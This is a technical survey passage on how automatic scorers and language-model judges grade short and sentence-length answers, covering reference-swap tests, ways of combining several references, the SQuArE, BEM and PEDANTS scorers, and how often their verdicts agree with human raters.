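The questions came from four datasets, with 1,000 each from NQ-Open, PopQA and SciQ (science questions) and 452 from FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time. In a random swap, r′ is the answer to another question in the same dataset, with the same type of entity where possible. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer, and Lee and colleagues kept it only if none of the judges accepted it as correct. They also checked the swaps and candidates by hand. The 13 judges were OpenAI, Llama (Meta)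 and Qwen (Alibaba) models, and all used the grading prompt from OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark.

The table has the results for random swaps on SciQ. The last two columns split the verdicts under the swapped reference, where the judge should accept t′ and reject t.

| Judge | Accuracy with r | Accuracy with r′ | Accepts t′ (should be 100%) | Accepts t (should be 0%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 14.5% |
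| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 32.1% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.2% | 44.2% | 40.4% | 52.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.6% | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.5% | 57.2% | 18.2% | 3.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 95.0% | 45.7% | 23.3% | 31.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 47.1% | 76.9% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 99.1% | 54.7% | 18.3% | 8.8% |
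| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 14.7% | 16.1% |
| Qwen-3-4B-think | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen-3-30B-think | 99.0% | 85.2% | 94.4% | 25.4% |

GPT-4o scored 49.8%, about what random guessing would give, but it did so by rejecting about 86% of the candidates of both kinds, as the last two columns show. A judge would reject both kinds if it accepted only answers that agreed with both the reference and its own knowledge, since no candidate can agree with both after a swap. A judge that ignored the reference would accept t, reject t′ and score 0%. Qwen-2.5-72B came closest to that, accepting 77% of the candidates that contradicted its reference.

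The "think" models, which write out their reasoning before the verdict, nearly always accepted a candidate that matched the swapped reference. The smaller one also accepted 76% of candidates that stated the real answer, so it usually accepted a candidate that matched either answer.

Using a larger model did not reduce the gap. Within Qwen-2.5, the gap on SciQ grew from 42 points for the 7B model to 58 for the 72B model. GPT-5 was the only judge with a small gap on every dataset, at most 2.8 points.

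Plausible swaps did less damage than random ones. GPT-4o's gap on SciQ was 22.0 points with plausible swaps and 48.7 with random ones, and on NQ-Open it was 13.0 and 37.3. Part of the effect of random swaps may therefore come from absurd answers, which a judge can reject even if it cannot produce the right one. Plausible swaps are closer to the errors in real reference sets, and most judges lost less than 6 points with them on every dataset except SciQ.

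### The evidence that stored knowledge is the cause

Lee and colleagues tested their explanation by choosing swapped references that match or contradict a judge's own answers. For each judge, they found the questions on which its answer differed from the original reference, and used that answer as the swapped reference r′. On NQ-Open the gap became almost zero, so the judges can evidently follow the instructions when the reference matches their own answers.

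This result is a little weaker than it looks. On these questions the original reference contradicts the judge's answer, so the gap should be negative if the judge always relied on stored knowledge over the reference. A likely reason it isn't negative is that a model tends to have low confidence in its answers to questions like these, so it follows the reference.

Two comparisons support the idea that the strength of a judge's knowledge matters. When the right answer was a person, Lee and colleagues replaced it with one of the 50 people in PopQA with the most Wikipedia views or one of the 50 with the fewest. Famous names caused a larger gap for every judge. Judges probably have strong associations with Dwayne Johnson, which make them less likely to follow a reference that says he played the Elephant Man. They probably have hardly any with an obscure name. In FreshQA, the gap was small for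 facts that change quickly and larger for stable ones, which appear repeatedly in the same form throughout the models' training data.

The judges' written reasoning is also consistent with this. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which GPT-4o gave the right verdict at first but the wrong one when it had to reason beforehand. In all 50, its reasoning used outside knowledge to override the reference. In the Mowgli example, GPT-4o wrote that the reference was incorrect and that the answer should be Shere Khan, then marked the candidate that matched the reference incorrect. Lee and colleagues chose these cases because reasoning had changed the verdict, so the sample can't show how common such overrides are.

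### Prompts that tell the judge to obey

Lee and colleagues tried four changes to GPT-4o's prompt. The table gives the gap in percentage points, so lower is better.

| Prompt | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | NQ-Open, random | NQ-Open, plausible | PopQA, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 37.3 | 13.0 | 27.1 |
| Base the verdict only on the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 | 22.5 | 11.2 | 18.5 |
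| Worked examples with swapped references | 49.2 | 26.6 | 33.3 | 15.6 | 25.9 |
| Reason before the verdict | 66.2 | 17.8 | 40.3 | 8.1 | 15.7 |
| Reason several times and take a vote | 65.4 | 11.8 | 42.7 | 7.1 | 16.7 |

The explicit instruction helped everywhere, but the SciQ verdicts still lost a third of their accuracy. Reasoning reduced the gap for plausible swaps and mostly increased it for random ones, although PopQA was an exception. Two grading prompts from earlier papers did not solve the problem either, and one had a gap of 74.3 points on SciQ. Lee and colleagues suggest fine-tuning judges on examples where the right verdict contradicts the judge's knowledge, but they did not test this.

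### Newer judges and encoder scorers

Two later papers changed the reference for judges of tool calls, the requests that a language model sends to other programs. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) replaced the right value of an argument in the reference with a wrong one. On two benchmarks, all four judges followed the altered reference. Their acceptance of right values fell by 15 to 57 points, and their acceptance of wrong values rose by 20 to 58. The judges behaved differently on a third benchmark, where the researchers had made the wrong values by rule. The contrast with GPT-4o on SciQ makes sense, because the right value of an argument usually depends on the task, and a judge has no stored fact to compare with the reference.

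*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) gave judges a reference from an unrelated record. The scores of QwQ-32B, a Qwen reasoning model, fell to the level it had without a reference. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed within 1.8 points of its scores with the correct reference. The paper interprets this as anchoring to any reference, though a judge that made little use of the reference's content might produce the same result.

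For factual questions, there seems to be no published swap test of judges newer than GPT-5, or of any trained encoder scorer. BEM and LERC were trained on labels that compare t with r, and in the ablations LERC's candidates alone predicted almost nothing, so both must depend a good deal on the comparison. A scorer trained on AVA's kind of data may rely more on plausibility. BERT-as-a-Judge is harder to predict, because Nemotron's instructions ruled out outside knowledge, but the references it was given were mostly true, so the training data contains few conflicts to learn from. The version without the question should be safer, since it can't recall the answer to a question it isn't given, but a candidate that repeats the question in its own sentence would make some of that knowledge usable again.

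### When overriding the reference is right

One could fairly object that a good grader should reject "Bing Russell", because the aim is to find out whether answers are true. Real references do contain errors. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic answer checking, cites a study in which 16.4% of the model answers marked wrong were correct, because the reference answers were incomplete or the equivalence check had failed.

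In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) had annotators check the existing reference-based labels of 400 answers to short factual questions by looking up the facts. They estimate that about 30% of the answers labelled incorrect were factually correct, while only about 4% of those labelled correct were wrong. A match with the reference is therefore strong evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong.

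Their own grader, FactForm, uses this asymmetry. It accepts an answer that matches the reference unless a check finds serious factual errors. If the answer doesn't match, it uses a note drawn from Wikipedia, then the judge's own knowledge if the note doesn't settle the matter. Its balanced error, the average of its error rates on right and wrong answers, was 0.077, against 0.112 for the best judge that saw only references. Without the Wikipedia note it was 0.087, so the judge's own knowledge was useful when an answer didn't match the reference.

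GPT-4o mainly failed the swap test in the opposite direction, by rejecting answers that matched the reference. Rejecting such an answer can help only if the reference is wrong and the judge's own answer is right. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 references are wrong, that the judge's own answer is wrong on 100 of the questions, and that these errors are independent. A judge that always followed its own answer would then correct 40 × 0.9 = 36 wrong references and overrule 960 × 0.1 = 96 good ones. Under these assumptions, overriding the references helps only if the judge makes fewer errors than the people who wrote them.

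Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found in *No Free Labels* that judges also struggle to grade answers to questions they can't answer themselves, which is where they most need a reference. When given better references, the small Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with people more often than GPT-4o did when given model-written references. If a judge shares a misconception with the system it grades, its own knowledge will support the system's wrong answer.

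In some uses the reference is right by definition. A company may test a system on its internal rules, a benchmark may contain facts from after the judge's training, and some tests use invented facts to see whether a system reads its sources. Overriding the reference is always an error in these cases. Even for ordinary facts, simple matching is hard to beat when references are complete and current. On the answers that the reference-based labels had marked correct, Feng and colleagues' plain reference judge had a balanced error of 0.192, against 0.244 for FactForm.

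A judge can also flag a possibly bad reference separately from its verdict. FactForm already has one field for how the candidate relates to the reference and another for the judge's own assessment of the answer. A person can then check the questions where the two fields disagree and correct any bad references. GPT-4o's verdict of "incorrect" alone doesn't indicate that the reference may be wrong.

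## Scoring against several references, right and wrong

A true, up-to-date reference may be only one of several right answers. "What is a band?" has more than one because "band" has two senses. Gabburo and colleagues, who built SQuArE to compare a candidate answer with several references at once, describe two other kinds of question. "When is the next world cup?" leaves out the sport. In 2023, when they wrote, the right answer was 2026 for football and 2023 for cricket, so a scorer with only the football reference would reject a correct answer about cricket. "Who is Barack Obama?" has an answer spread over several facts. If one reference covers his presidency and another his years in the Senate, neither is enough on its own to confirm a candidate answer that mentions both.

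Many things also have several names. *What's in a Name?* (Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber, 2021) gives the example of a question about Apple's chief executive. Natural Questions lists only "Timothy Donald Cook" as the answer, so exact match rejects "Tim Cook". The paper also cites a 2020 competition in which people judged nearly a third of the answers that matched no reference to be definitely or possibly correct.

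### Three ways to combine references

Let S be a scorer's output and $r_1, \dots, r_k$ the references for a question. The scorer can compare the candidate with each reference separately and average the scores, or it can keep only the highest score:

$$S_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} S(q, r_i, t), \qquad S_{\text{max}} = \max_i\, S(q, r_i, t)$$

Keeping the highest score means accepting a match with any one reference. The third way is to put all the references into one input and compute a single score, $S(q, r_1, \dots, r_k, t)$.

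Vu and Moschitti averaged AVA's scores across references when they used it to grade whole systems. They chose the threshold at which AVA's estimate of system accuracy came closest to the accuracy people had measured on development data. Averaging evens out errors in the separate comparisons when the references all give the same answer in different words, but it works badly when they give different answers, because a right candidate then agrees with only some of them.

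The table has invented scores for "What is a band?" with three references. Two describe a fastening strip and one a group of musicians.

| Candidate | r₁: strip | r₂: strip | r₃: musicians | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A group that plays music together (right) | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| A narrow strip of land (wrong) | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| A group of actors who tour together (wrong) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

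At a threshold of 0.5, averaging rejects the right answer, although it matches r₃ almost perfectly. Lowering the threshold enough to accept it would also accept the strip of land, which has the same average. Taking the highest score accepts the right answer and rejects the strip of land, but because of one mistaken comparison it also accepts the actors, an answer that averaging would reject.

### Why longer lists let in more wrong answers

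Each added reference gives a wrong candidate another chance to match. If the scorer wrongly accepts a candidate against any single reference with probability ε, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false acceptance among k references is

$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^k$$

With ε = 5%, the chance of a false acceptance would be 23% for five references and 51% for fourteen if mistakes were independent. The true increase is smaller, because a candidate that resembles one reference tends to resemble others like it. But adding references never lowers the highest score, so false acceptances can only stay the same or increase.

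Si and colleagues expanded the reference answers in three datasets by adding other names for the same thing. They took the names for Natural Questions and SQuAD from Freebase, a database of facts. For TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, they used names its creators had collected from Wikipedia. The average number of references per question rose from 1 to 14 on TriviaQA, from 1.7 to 13 on Natural Questions and from 1 to 5.6 on SQuAD. A system's exact match score rose from 49.9% to 54.7% on TriviaQA, but by only 1.5 points on Natural Questions and 0.7 on SQuAD, where fewer answers are names.

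Si and colleagues point out that any system would get a perfect score if the list of reference answers contained every possible string. They therefore checked 50 newly accepted answers from each dataset by hand, and found 48 right on Natural Questions, 47 on SQuAD and all 50 on TriviaQA. Exact match is a strict comparison, so a long list of references does little harm as long as the names in it are right.

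Another name for a reference answer can be wrong for a particular question. One SQuAD question asks for Everton football club's semi-official nickname, and the reference is "the people's club". The added name, "Everton F. C.", refers to the same club but is not its nickname. Another question asks in which French city a torch relay started, and the database wrongly gave "France" as another name for "Paris". Both examples come from a check of training passages that contained an added name but not the original answer. On SQuAD, 16 of the 50 passages were wrong. TriviaQA's own lists of names also have faults. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) examines TriviaQA questions on which judges disagreed, and finds that most of the listed examples had conflicting names and some mixed right labels with wrong ones.

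A wrong name among the references does more damage with a learned scorer than with exact matching, because the scorer also accepts answers that resemble that name. In the evaluation by Feng and colleagues, BEM and the classifier from *PEDANTS* both kept the highest score over the references. Factually wrong answers scored an average of 0.395 with BEM and 0.318 with the *PEDANTS* classifier, but 0.027 with a language model that read the whole list and returned a yes-or-no verdict. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of taking the maximum, since the language model is also far larger and BEM tends to accept invented details even with one reference.

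### How much a learned scorer gains from more references

SQuAD's development questions have three references on average. Bulian and colleagues graded three systems with one reference per question and then with all the references. The last column has the accuracy according to their raters.

| System | Token F1, one reference | Token F1, all | BEM, one reference | BEM, all | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
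| BiDAF | 73.3 | 80.8 | 80.4 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| XLNet | 86.6 | 94.2 | 92.1 | 96.0 | 96.7 |
| Luke | 87.3 | 95.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 | 96.8 |

The extra references add about 7.5 points under token F1 and about 4 under BEM. The smaller gain under BEM would be expected if it already accepts many of the answers that the extra references cover. SQuAD's references for a question often differ only in how much of a phrase they include.

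Bulian and colleagues conclude that BEM is much more robust to the number of references. It is, but it does not make extra references unnecessary. With one reference, BEM is still 2.8 to 4.5 points below the human figures. Token F1 with all references is closer for every system, at 1.8 to 2.5 points below. (Part of that closeness is luck, since token F1 averages partial credit and does not count accepted answers.)

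With all references, BEM scores BiDAF more than a point above the human figure, so it must have accepted more wrong answers than it rejected right ones. BiDAF gives more wrong answers than the other two systems, so BEM has more chances to accept one by mistake. Part of BEM's four-point gain may therefore come from accepting wrong answers.

### SQuArE

SQuArE reads all the references together, and some of them are answers that people marked wrong. It works as follows:

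1. Take a question q and one of its marked answers as the candidate t. The human mark is the label to predict.
2. Take other marked answers to the same question as references, both right ones ($r^+$) and wrong ones ($r^-$).
3. Join everything into one sequence, with a short prefix that names the role of each text:

$$\text{Question: } q \quad \text{Target: } t \quad \text{Pos\_Ref: } r^+_1 \,\cdots\quad \text{Neg\_Ref: } r^-_1 \,\cdots$$

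4. Pass the sequence through DeBERTaV3-Large, a newer encoder than BERT with 24 layers, and output a correctness score between 0 and 1.

The prefixes matter because right and wrong references can look alike, and the scorer has to treat them in opposite ways. The encoder learns what the prefixes mean during training. Gabburo and colleagues trained for 20 passes with a learning rate of 0.000001 and kept the version with the best AUROC on validation data. They used five references per question but do not report how many were right and how many were wrong.

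Using several references requires no extra annotation, because WQA already has about 15 marked answers per question. It does require a longer input, since five sentences as long as AVA's reference for California would not fit into AVA's limit of 128 tokens. But SQuArE takes only one pass per candidate, while scoring against each of five references separately and then averaging the scores or taking the highest takes five.

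A known wrong answer can rule out a candidate that the right references leave open. Gabburo and colleagues give the question "Which movies of Dwayne Johnson released in 2017", with a right reference that gives that year for the premiere of *Baywatch*. Two candidates are "Baywatch and Jungle Cruise" and "The Fate of the Furious and Baywatch". Both name *Baywatch* and a film that the reference does not mention, so they look equally good. A wrong reference gives 2021 as the release year of *Jungle Cruise*, which counts against the first candidate and makes the second more likely to be right.

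The wrong reference in this example is true but doesn't answer the question, and it helps because it supplies a date. Other wrong references are false, and help when a system makes the same mistake. Agreement with either kind is a strong reason to reject a candidate, but disagreement is only weak evidence that the candidate is right, because a question usually has many other wrong answers.

The example also shows why the scorer should receive all the texts in one input. "Baywatch and Jungle Cruise" resembles both the right and the wrong reference, so separate similarity scores would roughly cancel out. With a single input, the scorer can link *Jungle Cruise* in the candidate to the year 2021 in the wrong reference and to the year 2017 in the question.

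### The number of references or the wrong ones?

Gabburo and colleagues compared these versions on WQA:

| References | Accuracy | AUROC | Correlation with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 0.851 | 0.750 |
| One wrong | 80.0% | 0.864 | 0.763 |
| One right | 80.9% | 0.873 | 0.771 |
| Five right | 81.5% | 0.885 | 0.783 |
| One to five, mixed | 82.0% | 0.889 | 0.786 |
| Three, mixed | 82.1% | 0.889 | 0.787 |
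| Five, mixed | 83.3% | 0.896 | 0.793 |

Accuracy rises by 2.4 points when five references, some right and some wrong, replace a single right one, which removes about one error in eight. Going from one right reference to five adds 0.6 points, and replacing some of the five with wrong ones adds the other 1.8, three-quarters of the gain. AUROC rises by almost the same amount in each step, 0.012 in the first and 0.011 in the second. The difference between the two measures suggests that some of the accuracy gain came from scores falling more neatly on either side of the threshold, not from a better ordering of the answers.

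Even the 0.6-point gain may overstate the value of adding correct references. Gabburo and colleagues trained the single-reference scorer with AVA's settings. If those settings include AVA's encoder, RoBERTa-Base, then the five-reference scorer also had a much larger encoder and trained for ten times as many passes through the data, so the four extra references might have added almost nothing.

The comparison between five right and five mixed references is cleaner, since both versions are SQuArE. Three mixed references also beat five right ones, with less input text. Many questions may have fewer than five right answers available as references among 15 candidates, in which case the all-right version had fewer references than its name suggests. The paper does not say how such questions were handled.

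The number of references does seem to matter when they are mixed, since accuracy rises by 1.2 points from three to five. Using a random number between one and five, which averages three, works about as well as using exactly three. All these figures come from one dataset, with no repeated training runs, so differences of half a point are weak evidence.

Wrong references also have an advantage on WQA, because every reference comes from the same pool of retrieved sentences as the candidate. When developers grade a new system, its mistakes may be unlike those in the pool, and wrong references would then help less. Results were still encouraging on Amazon's private voice-assistant questions, where accuracy was 22.2% above the version without the question, compared with 8.0% for the scorer with one right reference.

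### References in the scorers of 2025 and 2026

Recent trained scorers have mostly gone back to using one reference. BERT-as-a-Judge, by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, takes a single reference as input. *AutoVerifier* (2026), a method that learns from a verifier's recurring errors, also takes one question, one reference and one response. Lee and colleagues note that some benchmarks have several references per question, but assume one for simplicity.

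Generative judges often receive the whole list and are instructed to accept a match with any item. This combines the joint input with the any-match rule. In the judge prompt from *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), a study of systems that retrieve documents before answering, each acceptable answer on the list counts as a full answer. The prompt in *Return or Revise?* (2026), on when such systems should revise an answer, also has a field for the name that the candidate matched, so a person can check the match.

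Long lists of reference answers can confuse language-model judges. *CLEV* (2025), which combines the votes of several such judges, puts all the references into the prompt and reports that the judges had trouble recognising the range of correct answers, particularly on TriviaQA.

A long list may also contain only one answer, written in several ways. For "What is the largest city in Ohio?", TriviaQA's list includes "Cleveland, Ohio" and the misspelling "Clevelnad", but the largest city is now Columbus. Given this list, Feng and colleagues' yes-or-no judge rejected Columbus. Across 624 answers used in development, reference-based yes-or-no judging made 66 false rejections and 5 false acceptances, and most of the false rejections involved incomplete references.

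Known wrong answers are still used mainly in work on TruthfulQA, a 2021 benchmark built around common misconceptions, which supplies true and false answers to each question. *No One Size Fits All* (2026) describes one of the benchmark's original measures as the candidate's similarity to the closest true answer minus its similarity to the closest false one. *Listen to the Layers* (2026), on reducing false statements by language models, instead gives a judge both lists and asks which the candidate agrees with. Most datasets have no list of wrong answers. *CHORD* (2026), a method for detecting false statements, includes a field for incorrect answers in its data format but leaves it empty for TriviaQA because that dataset supplies none.

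No trained scorer from 2025 or 2026 seems to use wrong answers as references, as SQuArE does. The data for BERT-as-a-Judge could be used to train one, since it contains labelled answers from 36 models to the same benchmark questions. The answers labelled wrong could serve as wrong references without further labelling.

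## How often the verdicts match people's on single answers

How often a scorer agrees with people depends on how closely the answers resemble its training data. Several research groups have tested BEM, for example, on answers unlike those it was trained on.

### Answers like those in training

BEM's test set, like its training data, consists of short SQuAD answers that do not match the reference exactly. Bulian and colleagues compared the verdicts of BEM and five other measures with those of their human raters.

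| Measure | Verdicts that match the raters' | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 54.7% | – |
| BERTScore, tuned threshold | 70.9% | 0.52 |
| BLEURT | 73.0% | 0.64 |
| LERC, tuned threshold | 80.7% | 0.68 |
| Token F1, tuned threshold | 82.9% | 0.69 |
| BEM | 89.7% | 0.79 |

Exact match rejects every pair in this set, so its 54.7% accuracy is the share that the raters also rejected. BLEURT is a learned measure from Google for judging generated text such as translations. Its accuracy may be a little low because Bulian and colleagues left its threshold at 0.5. It ranks the answers much better than BERTScore does, and a tuned threshold might have widened its small lead in accuracy. BEM makes about two-fifths fewer errors than token F1, the next best measure.

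BEM was trained on answers from one kind of system, a small BERT-like network called Albert, but its verdicts are about equally accurate for other systems. They match the raters' on 88.8% of BiDAF's answers, 90.7% of XLNet's and 89.5% of Luke's. With token F1 and a threshold of 0.5, agreement falls as the systems get better, from 79.3% for BiDAF to 74.6% for Luke. This is probably because more of the stronger systems' answers that don't exactly match the reference are correct paraphrases, which token F1 tends to reject.

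BEM probably errs about twice as often as a single human rater. It disagrees with the majority vote on 9.3% of XLNet's answers, while a single rater probably disagrees with the consensus in only about 4% of cases. BEM seems closer to human reliability when compared with the rate at which two raters agree with each other, which is 92%.

### Other questions and whole sentences

Bulian and colleagues also tested BEM on NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions in which the system has to find its own passages. They took 300 answers that matched no reference exactly and judged them by hand. BEM's verdicts matched theirs on 87% of the answers. The margin of error for a sample this size is about 4 points, so the accuracy could be the same as on SQuAD. The questions were new to BEM, but the answers were still short spans copied from Wikipedia.

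Whole-sentence answers are harder to score than short ones. Gabburo and colleagues ran BEM on WikiQA and TREC-QA, where the references and candidates are sentences, and ran their own scorer, SQuArE, on the short-answer data used for BEM. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Scorer | Training answers | BEM's test set (phrases) | TREC-QA (sentences) | WikiQA (sentences) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
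| BEM | phrases | 0.959 | 0.819 | 0.553 |
| SQuArE | sentences | 0.718 | 0.969 | 0.851 |
| SQuArE, further trained on BEM's data | sentences, then phrases | 0.966 | – | – |

BEM's scores are close to useless on WikiQA. Its 86.3% accuracy there mostly reflects class imbalance. BEM probably does poorly because its training labels and WikiQA's labels mean different things. It learned to reject candidates that omit information in the reference, but a reference sentence contains facts the question didn't ask for, and a correct answer can omit all of them. BEM may do better on TREC-QA because the questions there ask for single facts, so two correct sentences usually share the important part.

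SQuArE has the opposite problem with BEM's phrases, but further training on a modest set of suitable labels was enough to fix it, raising accuracy on those phrases from 57.2% to 90.8%. SQuArE's encoder is much larger than BEM's, but with the same final training data it was only about one point more accurate.

SQuArE was trained only on sentences from web pages, but Gabburo and colleagues also tested it on generated sentences. Eight versions of T5, a text-generating Transformer, answered 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, and five online workers judged every answer.

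| Questions from | Accuracy, retrieved sentences | Accuracy, generated sentences | AUROC, retrieved | AUROC, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiQA | 91.9% | 69.4% | 0.851 | 0.819 |
| TREC-QA | 92.4% | 89.0% | 0.969 | 0.818 |
| MS MARCO (Bing searches) | – | 84.5% | – | 0.773 |

On WikiQA, accuracy fell by more than 22 points but the AUROC hardly changed, so the scores still separated right answers from wrong ones and the threshold was probably in the wrong place. On TREC-QA, accuracy held up, but the scores separated right answers from wrong ones much less well.

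### Open-domain answers in 2023

In two studies from 2023, people judged answers from the language models of the time. Those models are now far out of date, but the studies show how measures built for short answers performed on long ones.

Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, collected 12 systems' answers to 301 questions from NQ-Open, which gave 1,490 different answers. Two of the researchers judged each answer. They saw the question and the answer, but not which system had produced it or whether it was a reference answer, and they could use a search engine. They disagreed on 13.6% of the answers, and a third person decided those.

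People accepted 493 answers that matched no reference exactly. BEM rejected 217 of these, or 44%. The researchers also asked InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, whether each answer was correct, and it rejected 149 of the 493. GPT-4 rejected 137.

BEM rejected 44% of the right answers, a much higher rate than was possible on its own test set. There it misjudged 10.3% of all pairs, and 45.3% of the pairs were equivalent, so it rejected at most 23% of the equivalent answers. Most of the difference seems to come from the definition of a right answer. About 21% of the 493 answers were to questions with a list of possible answers, and 14% were to ambiguous questions or questions with a wrong reference. Rejected answers to list questions account for 14 of the 44 percentage points. BEM did hardly better than exact match on ambiguous questions and wrong references, and its rejections there account for another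 14 points. The answers in both groups were right but not equivalent to a reference, so rejecting them was consistent with BEM's training. It rejected roughly a quarter of the other answers, which differed from a reference in wording or level of detail.

False acceptances were mainly a problem with language models. When InstructGPT answered the questions without worked examples, it tended to write long statements with extra facts. People rejected 86 of its 301 answers, and 47 of those contained claims the researchers could not trace to a source. InstructGPT as a judge accepted 30 of the 47, BEM accepted 18 and GPT-4 accepted 9. BEM's result fits the warning from Bulian and colleagues that BEM tends to accept invented details, which are rare in its training data.

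The same figures show that BEM agreed with people on at most 80% of this system's answers. People accepted 215 of the 301 answers and BEM accepted 191. Since BEM wrongly accepted at least 18, it must have wrongly rejected at least 42, which makes at least 60 errors. The same calculation gives at most 86% agreement for InstructGPT as a judge of its own answers.

### EVOUNA

*Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) introduced a larger dataset, EVOUNA, of 24,790 answers. Five systems each answered 3,020 questions from Natural Questions and 1,938 from TriviaQA. Four of the systems are language models, and the fifth, FiD (Fusion-in-Decoder), generates a short answer from 100 retrieved passages. The researchers removed questions whose answers change over time and those with badly malformed references. They judged every answer against the references, even where a reference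 was factually wrong.

They compared BERTScore, BLEURT, GPT-3.5 as a judge, and lexical matching, but did not test BEM. Lexical matching meant exact match for FiD and, for the language models, checking whether a reference appeared anywhere in the answer. A second person judged 500 answers from each system on each dataset. The table gives the accuracy on Natural Questions. The row for accepting every answer shows the share of each system's answers that people marked right.

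| | FiD | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Bing Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 4.8 | 31.4 | 41.9 | 39.9 | 49.7 |
| Accepting every answer | 68.9% | 65.5% | 73.0% | 78.8% | 79.9% |
| BERTScore | 75.1% | 69.5% | 72.8% | 76.0% | 67.5% |
| BLEURT | 84.4% | 74.1% | 78.0% | 82.2% | 82.8% |
| Lexical matching | 89.7% | 84.8% | 80.3% | 82.5% | 82.3% |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 93.6% | 84.1% | 82.2% | 80.9% | 69.5% |
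| Second person | 96.3% | 96.8% | 95.6% | 96.6% | 95.5% |

On GPT-4's answers, no automatic measure beat marking every answer correct by more than 4 points. On Bing Chat's answers, BERTScore and the GPT-3.5 judge both did worse than marking every answer correct. People did not have this difficulty, so the long answers were clear enough to judge. On TriviaQA, lexical matching was right 90% to 92% of the time. The judge was right 81% to 96% of the time, and again did worst on Bing Chat's answers.

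The judge's accuracy fell steadily as answers got longer, from 90% on those of up to 35 tokens to 40% on those above 175. Most of its mistakes were false rejections. Over all the Natural Questions answers, it wrongly rejected 14.3% and wrongly accepted 3.3%. Lexical matching had a similar pattern (14.7% and 1.1%), while BERTScore's errors were split about evenly between the two types.

Some of the judge's errors came from the prompt. Its accuracy on Bing Chat's answers rose from 69.5% to 80.4% when Wang and colleagues told it to reason step by step before giving a verdict, but fell to 55.6% when they asked for the verdict first and the reason afterwards. Reasoning first lowered its accuracy on FiD's short answers by 3.4 points.

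If an answer had a direct part followed by an explanation, EVOUNA's annotators judged only the direct part. A false statement in the explanation therefore never made an answer wrong, so the figures don't show whether a measure would catch one.

Language-model judges have improved a great deal since then. *DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025) compared several with the majority vote of three people. On answers to NQ-Open questions, each judge's kappa was between 0.73 and 0.90. Kappa was between 0.22 and 0.44 for BERTScore, and between 0.37 and 0.48 for checking whether the answer contained a reference answer.

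### Learning from SQuAD alone

Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024) argue in *CFMatch* that BEM generalises badly because all its training data comes from SQuAD. They tested it on the language model Flan-T5 XL's answers to 1,688 questions from ROPES, which are about cause and effect in a described situation. They marked the answers themselves, and BEM's verdicts differed from theirs on 702 (42%). Token F1 with a threshold of 0.5 differed on 51, and exact match wrongly rejected 102.

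BEM mostly erred by accepting opposites and alternatives, such as "less" for "more", "planet B" for "planet A" or "Thursday" for "Wednesday". Many ROPES questions offer a choice between two things, so a wrong answer is often the other option, which is closely related in meaning to the right one. A wrong answer in SQuAD is usually some other phrase from the passage, so BEM could do well there by treating related phrases as equivalent, but this fails on ROPES. Word overlap has the advantage on ROPES because the right answers are short and Flan-T5 XL usually gave them in the reference's own words.

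Li and colleagues wanted a scorer that follows explicit rules and needs little computing power. They adapted the rules of organisations that judge human quiz contests, including the television show *Jeopardy!*, into a set of seven. One rule, for example, accepts well-known alternative names, and another requires exact dates and figures unless the question asks for an approximation. GPT-4 then wrote about 4,000 examples of the rules. The researchers checked 300 of GPT-4's judgements, most of them about numbers, and changed 180.

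CFMatch trains on these examples, BEM's data and the ROPES answers. It is a logistic regression, a classifier that adds up weighted features. Its features are the words in the three texts and the candidate's token precision, recall and F1. The model takes up less than a megabyte.

*PEDANTS*, the later version, adds two small classifiers that predict the type of question (who, when, how and so on) and which rule applies. The final classifier uses both predictions, so it can judge answers with the same word overlap differently. "Joseph Biden" for "Joe Biden" and "2021" for "Jan 20, 2021" both have a token F1 of about 0.5, but the first is right under the rule for names and the second is wrong under the rule for dates. PEDANTS graded 10,000 answers in about a minute on an ordinary processor. A fine-tuned RoBERTa took about five minutes on a graphics card, and GPT-4 took 140 minutes and cost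 $120.

For the expert test, Li and colleagues collected 371 answers from *Jeopardy!* contestants. The first ruling on each had been wrong, and experts or fans later corrected it. After these corrections, 68.5% of the answers counted as right.

| Scorer | Agreement with the final ruling |
|---|---|
| BERT trained on BEM's data | 27.5% |
| Token F1, threshold 0.5 | 29.6% |
| Exact match | 31.5% |
| CFMatch trained on BEM's data | 32.9% |
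| BERT trained on all the data | 34.2% |
| CFMatch trained on all the data | 36.4% |

Every scorer did worse than tossing a coin, and much worse than accepting every answer. These results make the scorers look worse than they are, because the set contains only answers that misled a professional judge, so correct answers tend to look wrong and incorrect ones tend to look right. The rule-based examples helped both kinds of scorer, but CFMatch judged only eight more answers correctly than BERT with the same training data.

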